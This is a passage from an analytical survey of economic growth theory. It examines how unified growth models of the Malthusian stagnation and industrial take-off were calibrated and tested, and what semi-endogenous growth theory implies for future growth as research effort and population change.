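In the simulation's Malthusian regime, population swings above and below a steady level instead of settling near it. The original paper doesn't mention these swings. When there are too many people for the land, income falls close to subsistence, parents have almost no time left for children, and the next generation is much smaller. That generation has plenty of land, so it has many children, and the cycle repeats.

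How strong the cycle is depends on the cost of children. If technology is constant and nobody has any education, the next generation's population is

(1/τ) × (1 − Ω × L^(1−α)) × L

where Ω combines subsistence, skills, technology and land. With Lagerlöf's values, a population 1% above its steady level leads to one about 1.3% below it in the next generation, so small disturbances grow. The swings are so large that he plots most of his results as averages over five generations. If τ is below about 0.135, the population eventually dies out.

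The cycles fade at the take-off because parents above the income threshold no longer change how many children they have when their income rises or falls. A large generation therefore no longer leads to a small one.

Lagerlöf compares this with the record for Europe, where population growth fluctuated widely for centuries and then became steadier. He claims only that epidemics and famines probably kill more people where land is already scarce, not that the model explains the Black Death. The cycles remain if some adults live for several generations, but they disappear if raising a child takes 28% of a parent's time instead of 15%. The take-off still happens at about the same date, which is reassuring, but the cycles depend on this one uncertain parameter.

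### Where the modern growth rate comes from

In the modern regime, a constant population keeps education and technological growth constant, so income per worker grows at a constant rate. Galor and Weil say that education and technological growth keep rising if population keeps growing, and fall if it shrinks. They don't firmly predict which will happen. The steady modern rate therefore depends on the assumption that population stops growing, or that its size stops affecting technological growth.

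It also depends on how technology grows. In the model, a given workforce improves technology by the same *percentage* in every generation, however advanced it is. If the workforce added the same *amount* each time, as Philippon's additive model implies, the growth rate would gradually fall even with a constant population.

Lagerlöf chooses γ so that population is constant, and he also caps population's effect on technology. The cap is unnecessary in his baseline. Without it, if population rises slightly above its modern level, technological progress speeds up, parents educate each child more and have fewer children, and population falls back. A calculation with his formulas shows that population and growth return to the same values as before. This feedback can steady growth, although the result holds for his formulas and not for every version of the theory.

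Neither version explains why the modern growth rate is about 2% a year, a question that other theories of constant modern growth address directly. The 2.4% in the simulation is an input, so a forecaster can't treat the constant growth at the end of the simulated path as evidence that growth will stay constant. The model also has no third threshold that could start another acceleration, so the fact that it doesn't predict one isn't evidence against one.

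### Testing the Malthusian stage

If the Malthusian account is right, societies with better land or technology before the Industrial Revolution should have had larger populations but not higher incomes. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. In the paper's version of the model, income settles at a level that doesn't depend on technology, which is the cost of raising a child divided by the share of income that parents spend on children.

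They used the number of years since a country's inhabitants took up farming as a proxy for technology, because places that started early were still ahead in writing, metalwork and transport thousands of years later. Across 147 countries, a 1% longer farming history was associated with a 1.09% higher population density in 1500. Something else might have caused both early farming and dense population, so they also made an estimate using only the differences in farming history that came from the wild plants and animals available for domestication. That estimate was higher, at 2.08%, in a sample of 96 countries.

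Income estimates exist for far fewer countries. The table compares the effects on density and income within this smaller group.

| Year | Countries | Density: 1% longer farming history | Income: 1% longer farming history | Density: 1% better land | Income: 1% better land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 29 | 1.01% | 0.11% | 0.68% | 0.00% |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83% | 0.07% | 0.36% | −0.02% |
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34% | 0.16% | 0.58% | 0.04% |

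All the effects on density are statistically significant, and none of the effects on income are. But with 31 countries, the lack of a significant effect on income is weak evidence that there was none. The estimated income effect for 1500 is 0.16%, with a standard error of 0.136, so the true effect could plausibly be as high as 0.43%, about a third of the estimated effect on density.

The data are a bigger worry. The income estimates come from Maddison and the population estimates from McEvedy and Jones. If Maddison filled gaps by assuming that everyone lived near subsistence, his estimates would hardly vary between countries even if actual incomes did. Maddison denied doing this, and Ashraf and Galor got broadly similar results when they gave more weight to countries with more frequent income data. They say less about the population estimates, where the circularity that Guinnane criticized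 could by itself create a link between technology and density.

Other evidence for the Malthusian account doesn't depend on these two sources. Galor lists supporting studies of pre-industrial China, England, Germany, Italy, Spain and Scandinavia. English real wages were about the same in 1800 as in 1300, according to work that Galor and Weil cite. It would be hard to explain so little change over five centuries without something like population pressure.

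We learn little about how the Malthusian stage ended from a successful test of that stage, because Kremer's model makes the same prediction about it, as does a model in which technology improves for no stated reason. The Galor–Weil model differs from both in its account of education and fertility.

### Fewer children, more education

In the Galor–Weil account, faster technological change has to raise the return to education, and parents who want more education for their children have to respond by having fewer children.

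The second step has broader support. Galor cites studies that find a trade-off between the number of children and their education in the United States, Germany, France, Ireland, England, China and Nigeria. Some cover periods before or during the demographic transition, which matters because the trade-off might have appeared only after states made schooling compulsory.

One of the more direct tests of the first step comes from twentieth-century India. Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found that the new crop varieties of the green revolution raised the return to schooling, and that more children then enrolled. Schultz described a similar situation, in which farmers face methods their parents never used. But India could import both the seeds and the schools, and Galor and Weil warn that their model doesn't fully apply to such countries.

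France is an awkward case for the model because fertility there started to fall in the middle of the eighteenth century, nearly a century before the rest of Western Europe, including England, where industry was more advanced. Galor accepts that the early decline was probably cultural and attributes only the steep fall after 1870 to technology. He may well be right, but then fertility can fall for reasons outside the model, and late nineteenth-century declines elsewhere could also have been partly cultural.

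### Did early English industry need education?

Critics object that the first factories needed few educated workers. English children born at the start of the nineteenth century received 2.3 years of schooling on average, and many early machines let employers replace craftsmen with unskilled labour. If education didn't matter until the late nineteenth century, it can't have started the take-off a hundred years earlier.

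Galor replies by citing several studies of early industrialization. Alexandra de Pleijt and colleagues studied how the spread of steam engines in England affected workers' skills, and Galor reads their results as evidence that the new technology and skilled labour went together. He cites similar findings for France and Germany. Jakob Madsen and Fabrice Murtin concluded that education was a dominant driver of British growth between 1270 and 2010.

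These replies only partly meet the objection. A mechanic who learned to maintain a steam engine as an apprentice was skilled, but that skill didn't require the schooling that, in the model, makes raising a child take more resources. The German study covers a country that was catching up with Britain, so education could help its people adopt machines invented elsewhere. And a result covering more than seven centuries could hold even if education contributed little in the decades around 1800.

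The objection is also stronger against some versions of the theory than others. In the original model, education starts the take-off. In Lagerlöf's simulation, technological progress and population growth can speed up for generations before anyone goes to school, and education begins at about the time population growth starts to fall. That order fits England better. It also means that population size alone drives the early acceleration, so the model explains the first stage in much the same way as Kremer's.

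### Galor's current version

Galor's 2025 review keeps the threshold and the fall in fertility but gives education a more gradual role. Basic schooling becomes useful early in industrialization, while the demand for education that finally drives fertility down comes later. In *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations* (2026), Galor argues that through much of history the main obstacle to growth was less a lack of new technology than a lack of the conditions for skill formation, lower fertility and social adaptation.

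The review adds a second feedback loop, which Galor developed with Omer Moav. Some parents were slightly more inclined to invest in each child. Their children earned more and, in Malthusian conditions, left more descendants, so the inclination spread through culture or genetic inheritance and sped up technological progress. In this version, a take-off doesn't require a growing population.

His main evidence comes from the family records of nearly half a million descendants of settlers in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. Founders with moderately sized families had the most descendants after four generations, and their children were more likely to survive, marry and learn to read. This is good evidence that investing in children could lead to more descendants. But using it to explain faster technological progress over thousands of years means extrapolating from one unusual colony with abundant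 land.

Galor now thinks fertility could stay below replacement permanently. In the equations of the 2000 model, a shrinking population means less education and slower technological growth. Galor is more optimistic, arguing that smaller families will be better educated, that more women will work, and that AI could speed up innovation even as the population shrinks. The model has no term for AI's effect on innovation, because it assumes that all ideas come from people.

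## Other take-off models and what their calibrations assume

In the Galor–Weil model, faster technological change gives parents a reason to educate their children. Other models produce the same long stagnation and rapid take-off from different causes, including a technology that needs no land, better rewards for inventors, and longer lives. Economists mostly calibrate these models, choosing parameters so that the model reproduces selected facts, instead of estimating the parameters statistically. A fact used to choose a parameter can't also test the model, so readers need to know which parameters the economists fixed in advance, which facts they fitted the model to, and which facts remain to test it.

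### A technology that needs no land

*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 2002) describes an economy with two ways to make the same good. Family farms use land, labour and capital, while factories use only labour and capital. Both technologies are available from the start, and the productivity of each rises at a rate the model takes as given. Because land is fixed, output per worker falls as farms add workers. Factories can avoid this by adding machines along with workers.

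Nobody builds a factory until it can pay the wages and returns on capital that people already earn in farming. If w is the wage and r is the cost of renting a unit of capital, factories become profitable when

A > (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

where A is factory productivity and θ is capital's share of factory output. While everyone farms, population growth absorbs each improvement, so w and r stay constant. The right-hand side is then a fixed number, and factory productivity will pass it eventually if it keeps rising.

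In a simple example without capital, θ is zero and the condition becomes A > w. Suppose a farm worker earns 10 units of output and a factory worker would at first produce 2. Farm productivity rises by 3.2% per generation and land receives 30% of farm output, so population growth of 11% per generation keeps the wage at 10. Factory productivity rises by 10% per generation.

| Generation | Farm productivity | Population | Farm wage | Output per factory worker |
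|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 2.9 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 16 | 1.66 | 5.4 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 17 | 1.71 | 6.0 | 10 | 10.1 |

For sixteen generations, a factory would lose money. In the seventeenth, an owner can pay the farm wage and keep 0.1 units per worker. Farming improves by 71% in the meantime, but this doesn't delay the switch to factories, because the larger population keeps wages from rising. The switch would happen even if factories improved more slowly than farms. If factory productivity rose by only 1% per generation, the switch would come in generation 162. With generations of 35 years, the wait would be about 5,700 years instead of 600.

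This is why Hansen and Prescott call the transition inevitable, given positive productivity growth. But they assume that factory productivity rises for centuries before anyone builds a factory. If it levelled off at 9 in the example, people would farm forever. They allow that bad policies or institutions could hold factory productivity down, and suggest that this may be why England industrialized before China.

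The parameter values come from the paper's preliminary 1998 version, which sets labour's share of output at 60% in both technologies. It tries several low values for capital's share in farming and settles on 10%, which leaves 30% for land. English population growth of 0.3% a year before 1800 determines the growth of farm productivity. Post-war growth in income per person, 2% a year, is also an input. It determines the growth of factory productivity, 51.8% per 35-year generation, which makes modern income per worker double each generation.

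Hansen and Prescott also assume the demographic transition. Based on data from the economist Robert Lucas, population growth in their model speeds up until living standards are twice the Malthusian level, then slows, reaching zero at 18 times that level. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain the slowdown.

The calibration does not use the price of land, so land prices can help test the model. In the simulation, factories take over almost completely within three generations, and land loses most of its value relative to output. In the United States, the value of farmland fell from 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 to 9% in 1990. This fall is good evidence for the model over Galor–Weil, whose production function keeps land equally important forever.

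The Black Death is a harder test. Between 1410 and 1510, the English population was about a third below trend and real wages were more than 50% above normal. Hansen and Prescott count this as a success for Malthusian theory, which correctly predicts that wages rise when population falls. But with their own shares for labour, capital and land, losing a third of the workers raises wages by less than 20%.

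Rising productivity could explain some of the difference. Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, apply the model to the historian Gregory Clark's English data for 1245–1845, in which productivity peaks in the fifteenth century. They add plagues that make each new generation a fifth smaller from 1295 to 1445. Simulated income per person then follows the actual swings quite well, although the actual population grew faster than the simulated one after 1445. The income comparison only partly tests the model, because they chose the Malthusian income level that best fitted incomes from 1245 to 1745.

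Factory productivity can't be measured for years when there were no factories, so Hansen and colleagues set it to first pass the threshold in 1745. They also choose its growth over the next century so that the demographic transition doesn't start before 1870, and impose long-run growth in output per person of 1.5% a year.

Hansen and colleagues then ask what would have happened if farm productivity had kept rising after 1445 instead of falling. The switch still comes in 1745, because a larger population brings wages back to their usual level, so the date isn't very sensitive to the history of farming. The result doesn't explain why factories became profitable in 1745 and not two centuries earlier or later, because the researchers chose that date.

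### Ideas and the rewards to invention

Charles Jones, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2001, starts his simulation in 25,000 BCE. He combines Kremer's loop between population and ideas with parents who choose how many children to have. His equation for ideas is

new ideas = δ × R^λ × A^φ

where R is the number of people looking for ideas and A is the stock of existing ones. A λ below 1 allows for several people discovering the same thing, φ measures how much earlier ideas help later research, and δ is a constant. The share of workers who look for ideas equals the share of output that inventors receive, whether from patrons, prizes or patents. Jones treats this share as a measure of property rights.

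As people become richer, fewer of them die. They also have more children at first, but later prefer to spend their time earning. Income per person takes off only if ideas accumulate fast enough to overcome the shortage of land. With Jones's units for ideas, this requires

λ / (1 − φ) > land's share of output

His values of 3/4 for λ, 1/2 for φ and 1/3 for land make the left-hand side 1.5, so the condition holds easily. If it failed, technology and population would grow forever without an industrial revolution.

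Jones's simulation needs 19 parameters. He takes land's share from Kremer and assumes that everyone dies if consumption falls to $50 a year. He also assumes that birth and death rates both approach zero as people become very rich. He fits mortality to seven observations and fertility to six, several of which are rough guesses.

With the share of workers looking for ideas fixed at 0.5%, Jones's model produces thousands of years of stagnation and a sharp rise around the time of the Industrial Revolution, but it overpredicts population. Jones then lets the share vary between dates and chooses the values that reproduce Kremer's population figures exactly. For periods when population grew too slowly to be consistent with any new ideas, he sets the share to zero and also lowers productivity. He fixes the twentieth-century share at 5%. By his own count, the exercise has about as many parameters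 as data points, so the perfect match to population doesn't test the model.

In this simulation, people produce about 110,000 times as many ideas per year in the twentieth century as between 25,000 and 10,000 BCE. Jones expresses this increase as the product of three factors.

| Source of the increase | Factor | Underlying change |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 108 | About 500 times as many workers, with an allowance for duplicated discoveries |
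| Earlier knowledge | 4 | About 18 times as large a stock of ideas |
| Rewards to invention | 245 | Share of workers looking for ideas rises from about 0.003% to 5% |

Jones concludes that better rewards for inventors were the most important cause of the transition to modern growth. Historians have made similar arguments, but his calculation uses no data on property rights. The factor of 245 is a residual, the increase in ideas needed to explain population growth after allowing for the number of people and what they already knew. It therefore includes errors in the population figures and the effects of anything the model leaves out, such as literacy, printing or scientific method.

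Some of the implied shares are hard to interpret as property rights. The share jumps about 22-fold around 5000 BCE, the date at which Kremer's and HYDE's population estimates disagree most. It's zero from 500 BCE to 600 CE and again in the seventeenth century, when Galileo and Newton were working. It also falls by half between the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Jones directly checks only his recent figure of 5%, comparing it with the roughly 3% of GDP that advanced countries spend on research and development, which reflects a narrower definition of ideas.

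Income per person is the main fact not used in the calibration, so it can help test the model. Jones's simulated income is nearly flat for millennia and then rises steeply, as it should, but the rise comes too late. Income grows from $559 in 1800 to only $603 in 1900 and $3,116 in 2000. In Roodman's series, it more than doubles between 1820 and 1913, and by 2000 it is nearly twice Jones's figure.

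The late rise in rewards affects Jones's best-known result. When he keeps the share of workers looking for ideas at its nineteenth-century value of 0.4%, the take-off comes more than 300 years later. He infers that some industrial revolution was inevitable, at least for his parameter values, but that the one that happened was not. That seems reasonable, but the figure of 300 years is doubtful because the world in his simulation was still poor in 1900, so the twentieth-century rise in rewards had to produce almost all of the take-off.

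Jones warns against taking the model's predictions for the future seriously. Even a perfect fit to the past does little to guarantee accurate predictions. In the simulation, population growth peaks in 2025, about sixty years after the real peak, and world population levels off above 25 billion around 2100. If φ is 0 instead of 1/2, population exceeds 250 billion before it levels off, though Jones finds that φ has little effect on most of his results about the past.

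### Longer lives and more schooling

Cervellati and Sunde (2015), in *The Economic and Demographic Transition, Mortality, and Comparative Development*, start from the fact that schooling takes years and is worthwhile only if people live long enough to use it. In their model, adults decide whether to become skilled. A more skilled generation improves technology, makes skills more valuable and helps the next generation live longer, so more of that next generation chooses schooling. This feedback does not depend on population size.

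They calibrate the model to Sweden, which has good records from the middle of the eighteenth century. Life expectancy at age five was about 48 more years in 1800, when they assume that 10% of people were skilled, and 76 in 2000, when nearly everyone was. These facts give

remaining years at age five = 45 + 31 × skilled share of the previous generation

For technology they use

growth per 20-year generation = 0.61 × skilled share

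The 0.61 comes from Swedish income growth of 2.4% a year between 1995 and 2010. The same equation gives growth of about 0.3% a year when only 10% of people are skilled.

The calibration takes the length of a generation, the retirement age and the 12 years of schooling directly from data. Its targets include fertility and child survival in 1800 and 2000, the spread of modern Swedish incomes, and the growth rate of technology around 1900, when fertility fell noticeably. The starting importance of skill in production affects only how many generations pass before the take-off. It is set at 0.04 so that the simulation takes 100 generations, from the year 0 to 2000, to reach modern growth.

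Cervellati and Sunde calibrated their model to 1800 and 2000, so the comparison with Swedish data mainly tests the years between. They find a good match for life expectancy, primary school enrolment and income per person. The model also reproduces the eventual fall in surviving children per adult, which earlier models had struggled to do, but it misses the rise early in the demographic transition. These matches are encouraging, though any smooth S-shaped curve that passes through both endpoints and rises at about the right time would fit fairly well.

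Data from other countries provide a more independent test because none of the calibration targets came from them. If all countries follow Sweden's path at different times, a country with a given level of schooling should resemble Sweden when it had that level in other ways too. Cervellati and Sunde compare this prediction with data for 1960 and 2000, and the model fits well how income, life expectancy and child mortality each vary with schooling. It fits less well for the least educated countries, where people lived longer than the model predicts, especially in 2000, and schooling spread faster after 1960 than it had in Sweden. A likely reason is that these countries could use medicines and methods developed elsewhere.

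These cross-country patterns are much less useful for testing the date of a take-off, because a model could match all of them and still get the date badly wrong. When Cervellati and Sunde lower baseline life expectancy by five years, the relationships between schooling and the other variables hardly change, but realistic differences in mortality can delay the take-off by more than a century.

In *The empirics of economic growth over time and across nations*, Cervellati, Meyerheim and Sunde (2022) extend a take-off model by adding machines and buildings that make skilled workers more productive. They calibrate the extended model to England, then simulate many countries that differ only in one starting condition, which determines when each country's demographic transition begins. Countries can adopt the leader's technology, but they benefit little from it until after their own transition.

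Cervellati and colleagues report that their model closely matches several patterns they didn't target, including differences between countries in income, productivity and capital per worker. Standard growth regressions also give similar results on the simulated and actual data. These results are broader support than a good fit to one country's history, but they only support the model's account of what happens during and after a transition, because the starting condition determines when each transition begins.

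In the model by Cervellati and colleagues, people accumulate skills and machines rapidly during the transition, so growth temporarily rises above its long-run rate and then slows. In most unified growth models, growth approaches the long-run rate from below. Cervellati and colleagues suggest that part of the recent slowdown in rich countries reflects the end of the temporary boost.

### A checklist for judging a calibration

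The table compares the models whose main inputs appear above.

| Model | Take-off date | Long-run growth of income per person | Main facts left as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Prescott | Depends on chosen starting values | Imposed, 2.0% a year | Falling value of land |
| Hansen and colleagues | Set to 1745 | Imposed, 1.5% a year | English population and, in part, incomes |
| Jones | Depends on shares fitted to population data | Zero, because population growth ends | Income per person |
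| Cervellati and Sunde | Set by the starting importance of skill | Imposed, 2.4% a year | Sweden between 1800 and 2000; other countries |

Modellers don't always list the take-off date as a calibration target, even when it is one. A reader can check for a starting value that only changes how long the take-off takes to arrive, such as Cervellati and Sunde's 0.04 or the starting population in Lagerlöf's calibration. If there is one, the model hasn't predicted the date, however closely the simulated curve matches the historical one.

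The long-run growth rates in the table range from zero to 2.4%, mostly because the economists chose different targets. Jones's rate of zero also results from a choice, his assumption that birth and death rates both approach zero. If the long-run birth rate were above the death rate, his model would give permanent growth in income.

All of these models produce stagnation followed by a take-off, so that sequence can't help us choose between them. Facts on which their predictions differ are more useful. The falling value of farmland favours Hansen and Prescott's model over models in which land stays equally important. Kremer's comparison of regions cut off from each other after the last Ice Age favours models like Jones's, in which more people produce more ideas, over Cervellati and Sunde's, in which population size has no effect. More than one mechanism may well have mattered, in which case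 a model with only one will overstate that mechanism's effect.

In Jones's simulation, a twelvefold difference in the share of workers looking for ideas changes the date of the take-off by more than three centuries. Modellers often report a single path from their preferred parameters, but a forecaster also needs the dates that other plausible values would give. If those dates are centuries apart for a take-off that has already happened, the model can't be used to predict the decade of a future one.

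### What one take-off says about another

Suppose two models reproduce the Industrial Revolution equally well, but only one contains a further threshold that the economy will cross this century. The historical record is equally likely under both models, so a forecaster should give the further threshold the same probability after looking at the record as before.

The models above are all of the second kind. In Hansen and Prescott's model, income per person approaches a constant growth rate once factories have replaced farms. An economist could add a third technology that would raise growth again, but would have to choose its starting productivity and how fast it improves. Existing data can't determine those values for a technology that nobody uses yet, just as data from before the Industrial Revolution couldn't determine them for factories. The word "inevitable" in these papers therefore applies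 only to a transition that the economists built into their models.

Defenders of this work can reply that a model can help a forecaster without supplying the probability of another take-off. A mechanism that has passed independent tests can show what would happen if some condition changed. In Jones's equation, for example, doubling the number of researchers raises the yearly number of new ideas by 68%. A forecaster can combine that result with a separate judgement about whether the number of researchers will double.

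This reply is right, but it applies only to the parts of a model that someone has tested. The 68% comes from a λ of 3/4, which Jones chose because it seemed reasonable given estimates of the returns to research. Fitting the model to the take-off didn't confirm that value. Cervellati and Sunde's link between schooling and life expectancy has better support, since it holds across countries that they didn't use to calibrate it. Even a well-tested link may fail outside the range of the data, as their results for the poorest countries show.

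Lanz, Dietz and Swanson (2017) make a conditional forecast in *Global population growth, technology, and Malthusian constraints*. They estimated a model of population, technology and farmland so that it closely reproduced world data from 1960 to 2010, then ran it forward. In the forecast, technological progress slows after 2010 while population keeps growing substantially. Readers can compare this with data since 2010. The forecast assumes that the same mechanisms continue to operate, and includes no estimate of the probability that a new one will replace them.

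## Why growth in the leading economies has been so steady

Most of the take-off models end in steady growth because the economists who calibrated them built in the modern growth rate. That rate is harder to explain, because many things that should raise growth have increased enormously over the past century while growth has hardly changed.

### More research, the same growth

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Charles Jones (1995) fitted a constant growth rate to US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The resulting forecast for 1987 was only about 5% too high. Income per person grew by 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and by 1.75% a year from 1929 to 1987.

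The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan, the number more than tripled between 1965 and 1987. Rich countries opened up to trade, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany raised their spending on machinery and other durable equipment from just over 4% of GDP to more than 7%. Fewer than a quarter of American adults had finished high school in 1940, but more than 80% had by 1993, according to *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002).

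These facts are a problem for any model in which a lasting increase in some cause of growth makes growth permanently faster. In the research-based models that Paul Romer and others built around 1990, a given number of researchers improves technology by a fixed percentage every year, so the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. Under these models, a fivefold increase in researchers should have raised growth from 2% a year to 10%. Jones also tested models in which investment drives growth, and found that a permanent rise in investment speeds up growth for eight to ten years at most.

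The 1929 forecast makes the record look more precise than it is. Average US growth rose by less than 0.1 percentage points between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, but the 95% range for the change runs from −1.69 to +1.88 points. That range includes a doubling of the growth rate, though not a fivefold increase. Growth was also less steady in other rich countries. It jumped in Japan, Germany, Italy and several others after the Second World War and then declined, probably because they were rebuilding. And the break Philippon finds in 1933 is in US TFP growth, so steady income growth doesn't mean that everything contributing to it was steady.

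### When ideas get harder to find

Jones proposed a way out in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Researchers still produce growth in his model, but each percentage improvement in technology can be harder to find than the last. This is semi-endogenous growth theory, in which long-run growth in income per person depends on growth in the number of researchers. Its central equation is

g_A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

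where A is technology, measured as TFP, g_A is its growth rate, L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated discoveries, as in Jones's take-off model. The new parameter, β, measures how quickly improvements get harder as technology advances. If β is zero, the equation turns back into the older kind of model.

For g_A to stay constant, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, L^λ grows at λn, while A^β grows at β × g_A. Setting the two equal gives the long-run growth rate:

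g_A = λn / β

As long as the number of researchers is growing, the growth rate of technology moves towards λn / β. When technology grows faster than this, improvements become harder to find more quickly than research effort increases, so growth slows. When it grows more slowly, research effort increases faster than the difficulty, and growth speeds up.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that β is 3.1 for the US economy as a whole when λ is 1. With this β, TFP can grow by about 0.3% a year (1% / 3.1) if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year. If the number of researchers doesn't grow, long-run TFP growth is zero. Once TFP has doubled, the economy needs about 8.6 (2^3.1) times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

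Progress wouldn't stop on the day the number of researchers stopped rising. If TFP growth started at 1% a year, it would fall to 0.5% after about 32 years and to 0.25% after about 97. Technology would go on improving without limit, but ever more slowly. (With a β of exactly 1, a constant number of researchers would produce additive growth.)

Where growth has been steady, an economist can estimate β by dividing the growth rate of research by the growth rate of technology. In the best-known case, computer chips, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, or grew about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that by the end of the period they studied, keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of 6% or 7% a year. That makes β about 0.2. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) reports values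 of β around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that the result depends on defining ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. If each idea adds a fixed amount instead, as in additive growth, the growth rate falls even when researchers are as productive as ever. This changes the conclusion for chips, where a β of 0.2 means that fixed-size improvements became easier, but not for the whole economy, where a β above 1 means that they are getting harder. The long-run growth rate is the same under either definition, so the dispute matters less to a forecaster than it might seem.

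The formula describes all the countries that produce new ideas as a group. Jones remarks that economic growth in Luxembourg and Singapore doesn't come only from ideas their own researchers invent. A country with a shrinking population can therefore keep its economy growing by using other countries' ideas, so comparing population growth between countries is a poor test of the theory.

### Where US growth came from

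If 1% growth in research supports only 0.3% growth in TFP, and population grows by about 1% a year, something other than population growth must account for most of America's 2% annual growth. Jones has calculated the sources of that growth twice, and the table gives his results in percentage points per year.

| Source of growth | Output per hour, 1950–1993 (2002 paper) | Income per person since the 1950s (2021 paper) |
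|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Larger share of workers doing research | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| Growing workforce, so more researchers | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | – | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | – | 0.2 |
| More capital relative to output | 0.09 | 0 |
| Workers moving from production to research | −0.01 | 0 |
| Total | 2.00 | 2.0 |

To estimate how much schooling contributed to growth, Jones's 2002 paper used the finding from labour economics that an extra year at school raises a worker's output by about 7%. Average schooling rose by about four years between 1950 and 1993, which by this measure raised output per worker by 28%, or a little over 0.6% a year.

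To measure research, he counted scientists and engineers in France, West Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. Their number grew by 4.8% a year. Only 1.2 percentage points of this came from growth in the five countries' workforces, and the other 3.6 came from a rising share of workers doing research. He multiplied both figures by 0.27, his estimate of the ratio λ / β, to get their effects on output.

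Population growth is the only source in the table that can continue forever. The others raise the level of income, but they add to growth only while they are changing. Years of schooling are limited by the length of a lifetime, and the share of workers doing research cannot exceed 100%. On these figures, more than 80% of US growth since 1950 came from sources that must eventually stop adding to growth.

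Growth in the leading economies could have looked steady even if most of it was temporary. Jones compares it to growth in an economy that invests a steadily rising share of its output. Each increase in the share adds a short burst of growth, and a smooth series of increases produces a smooth trend, which looks permanent until the share can't rise any further. Increases in schooling and research could have had the same effect. Nineteenth-century America may be a precedent. The economic historian Paul David found that much of its growth came from rising investment in machines and buildings. That source ran out too, but schooling and research took its place and growth didn't slow.

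This accounting assumes the theory is true, so it can't test the theory. In the 2002 paper, Jones chose the ratio of 0.27 so that the items would add up to 2%. In the 2021 paper, he assumed a ratio of 1/3 and calculated how fast the research share must have grown. His direct statistical estimates of the ratio ran from about 0.05 to 0.33, which puts population's contribution between 0.06 and 0.40 points. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), which he wrote with John Fernald, gives 0.38 points. The 0.3 figure for better use of talent is a rough allowance, based mostly on falling discrimination against women and Black Americans.

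The research figures also count only formal work in science and engineering, and Jones notes that they probably left out the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. If informal research has gradually become formal, the research share has risen less than it has in the official figures. When Jones halved the growth of the research share, the contribution of population growth rose to 25% of the total. The exact split is uncertain, but population growth plays a minor role in all of these versions.

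### What this predicts without AI

Jones's figures imply that growth would fall to 0.3% a year once schooling, the research share and the other temporary sources of growth stop rising. Income per person would then double about every 230 years, rather than every 35 years as it does now.

Schooling has levelled off. Americans born in the 1880s received about seven years and those born in the 1970s almost fourteen, but later cohorts have received no more. Research employment is still growing, but more slowly than before. In the United States its growth fell from 3.4% a year in 1981–2003 to 2.1% in 2003–2018, and in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 4.1% to 2.8%. With China and Russia included, growth slowed only slightly, from 3.2% to 3.0%. It isn't clear how much Chinese research has advanced the technological frontier and how much has helped China catch up.

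The slowdown could still be a long way off. Fewer than 1% of workers in the leading countries do research by the official definition, so the share has plenty of room to rise. Even if the share stopped rising today, growth would fall only gradually. With a β of 3 and workforce growth of 1% a year, TFP growth that starts at 1% would take about 29 years to fall halfway to its long-run rate of 0.33%.

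Many people who could do research also don't. Jones imagines that as China, India and other countries develop, the world could have three or even seven times as many researchers. That would eventually make incomes 44% or 91% higher, and he thinks it could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century. Women were still fewer than 12% of US inventors in 2016, and he cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could raise growth by as much as 0.3 points. These gains would postpone the slowdown but wouldn't change the growth rate the economy eventually settles at.

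A shrinking population makes the forecast much worse. In 2015–2020 women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average, below the level of about 2.1 that keeps a population stable. If the number of researchers falls at a constant rate η, technology stops at a finite level:

final A = present A × (1 + β × g₀ / (λη))^(1/β)

where g₀ is the present growth rate of technology. Suppose technology now grows by 1% a year, the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year, and β is 3.1. Technology then improves by a factor of about 1.9 in total, and never improves further. The older models reach a limit as well. With β at zero, the final level is about 7.4 times the present one.

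Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" scenario, in which living standards stagnate while the population disappears. It requires the number of researchers to fall, not just the population. If the population halved while the share of people doing research tripled, there would be 50% more researchers than today. Because that share is small, it could rise for a long time to offset a shrinking population, though not forever. If machines did the research, it would no longer depend on population size.

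### Theories in which growth stays steady

Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto and others kept the assumption that the same research effort always yields the same percentage improvement, but applied it to each product separately. As the population grows, people create more products, and the extra researchers spread among them. If an economy grows from 100 researchers and 10 products to 200 researchers and 20 products, each product still has 10 researchers and improves no faster than before.

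Growth in these models depends on the share of people who do research, not their total number. The present rate can therefore continue with a constant population, and a lasting rise in the research share makes growth permanently faster. If the population shrinks, growth continues if the number of products falls at the same rate, but if all the products remain, each gets fewer and fewer researchers.

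But the research share more than quadrupled in Jones's five countries between 1950 and 1993, and growth didn't speed up. Supporters prefer to measure research relative to the size of the whole economy, and report that their models predict TFP growth outside the fitted data better than semi-endogenous models do.

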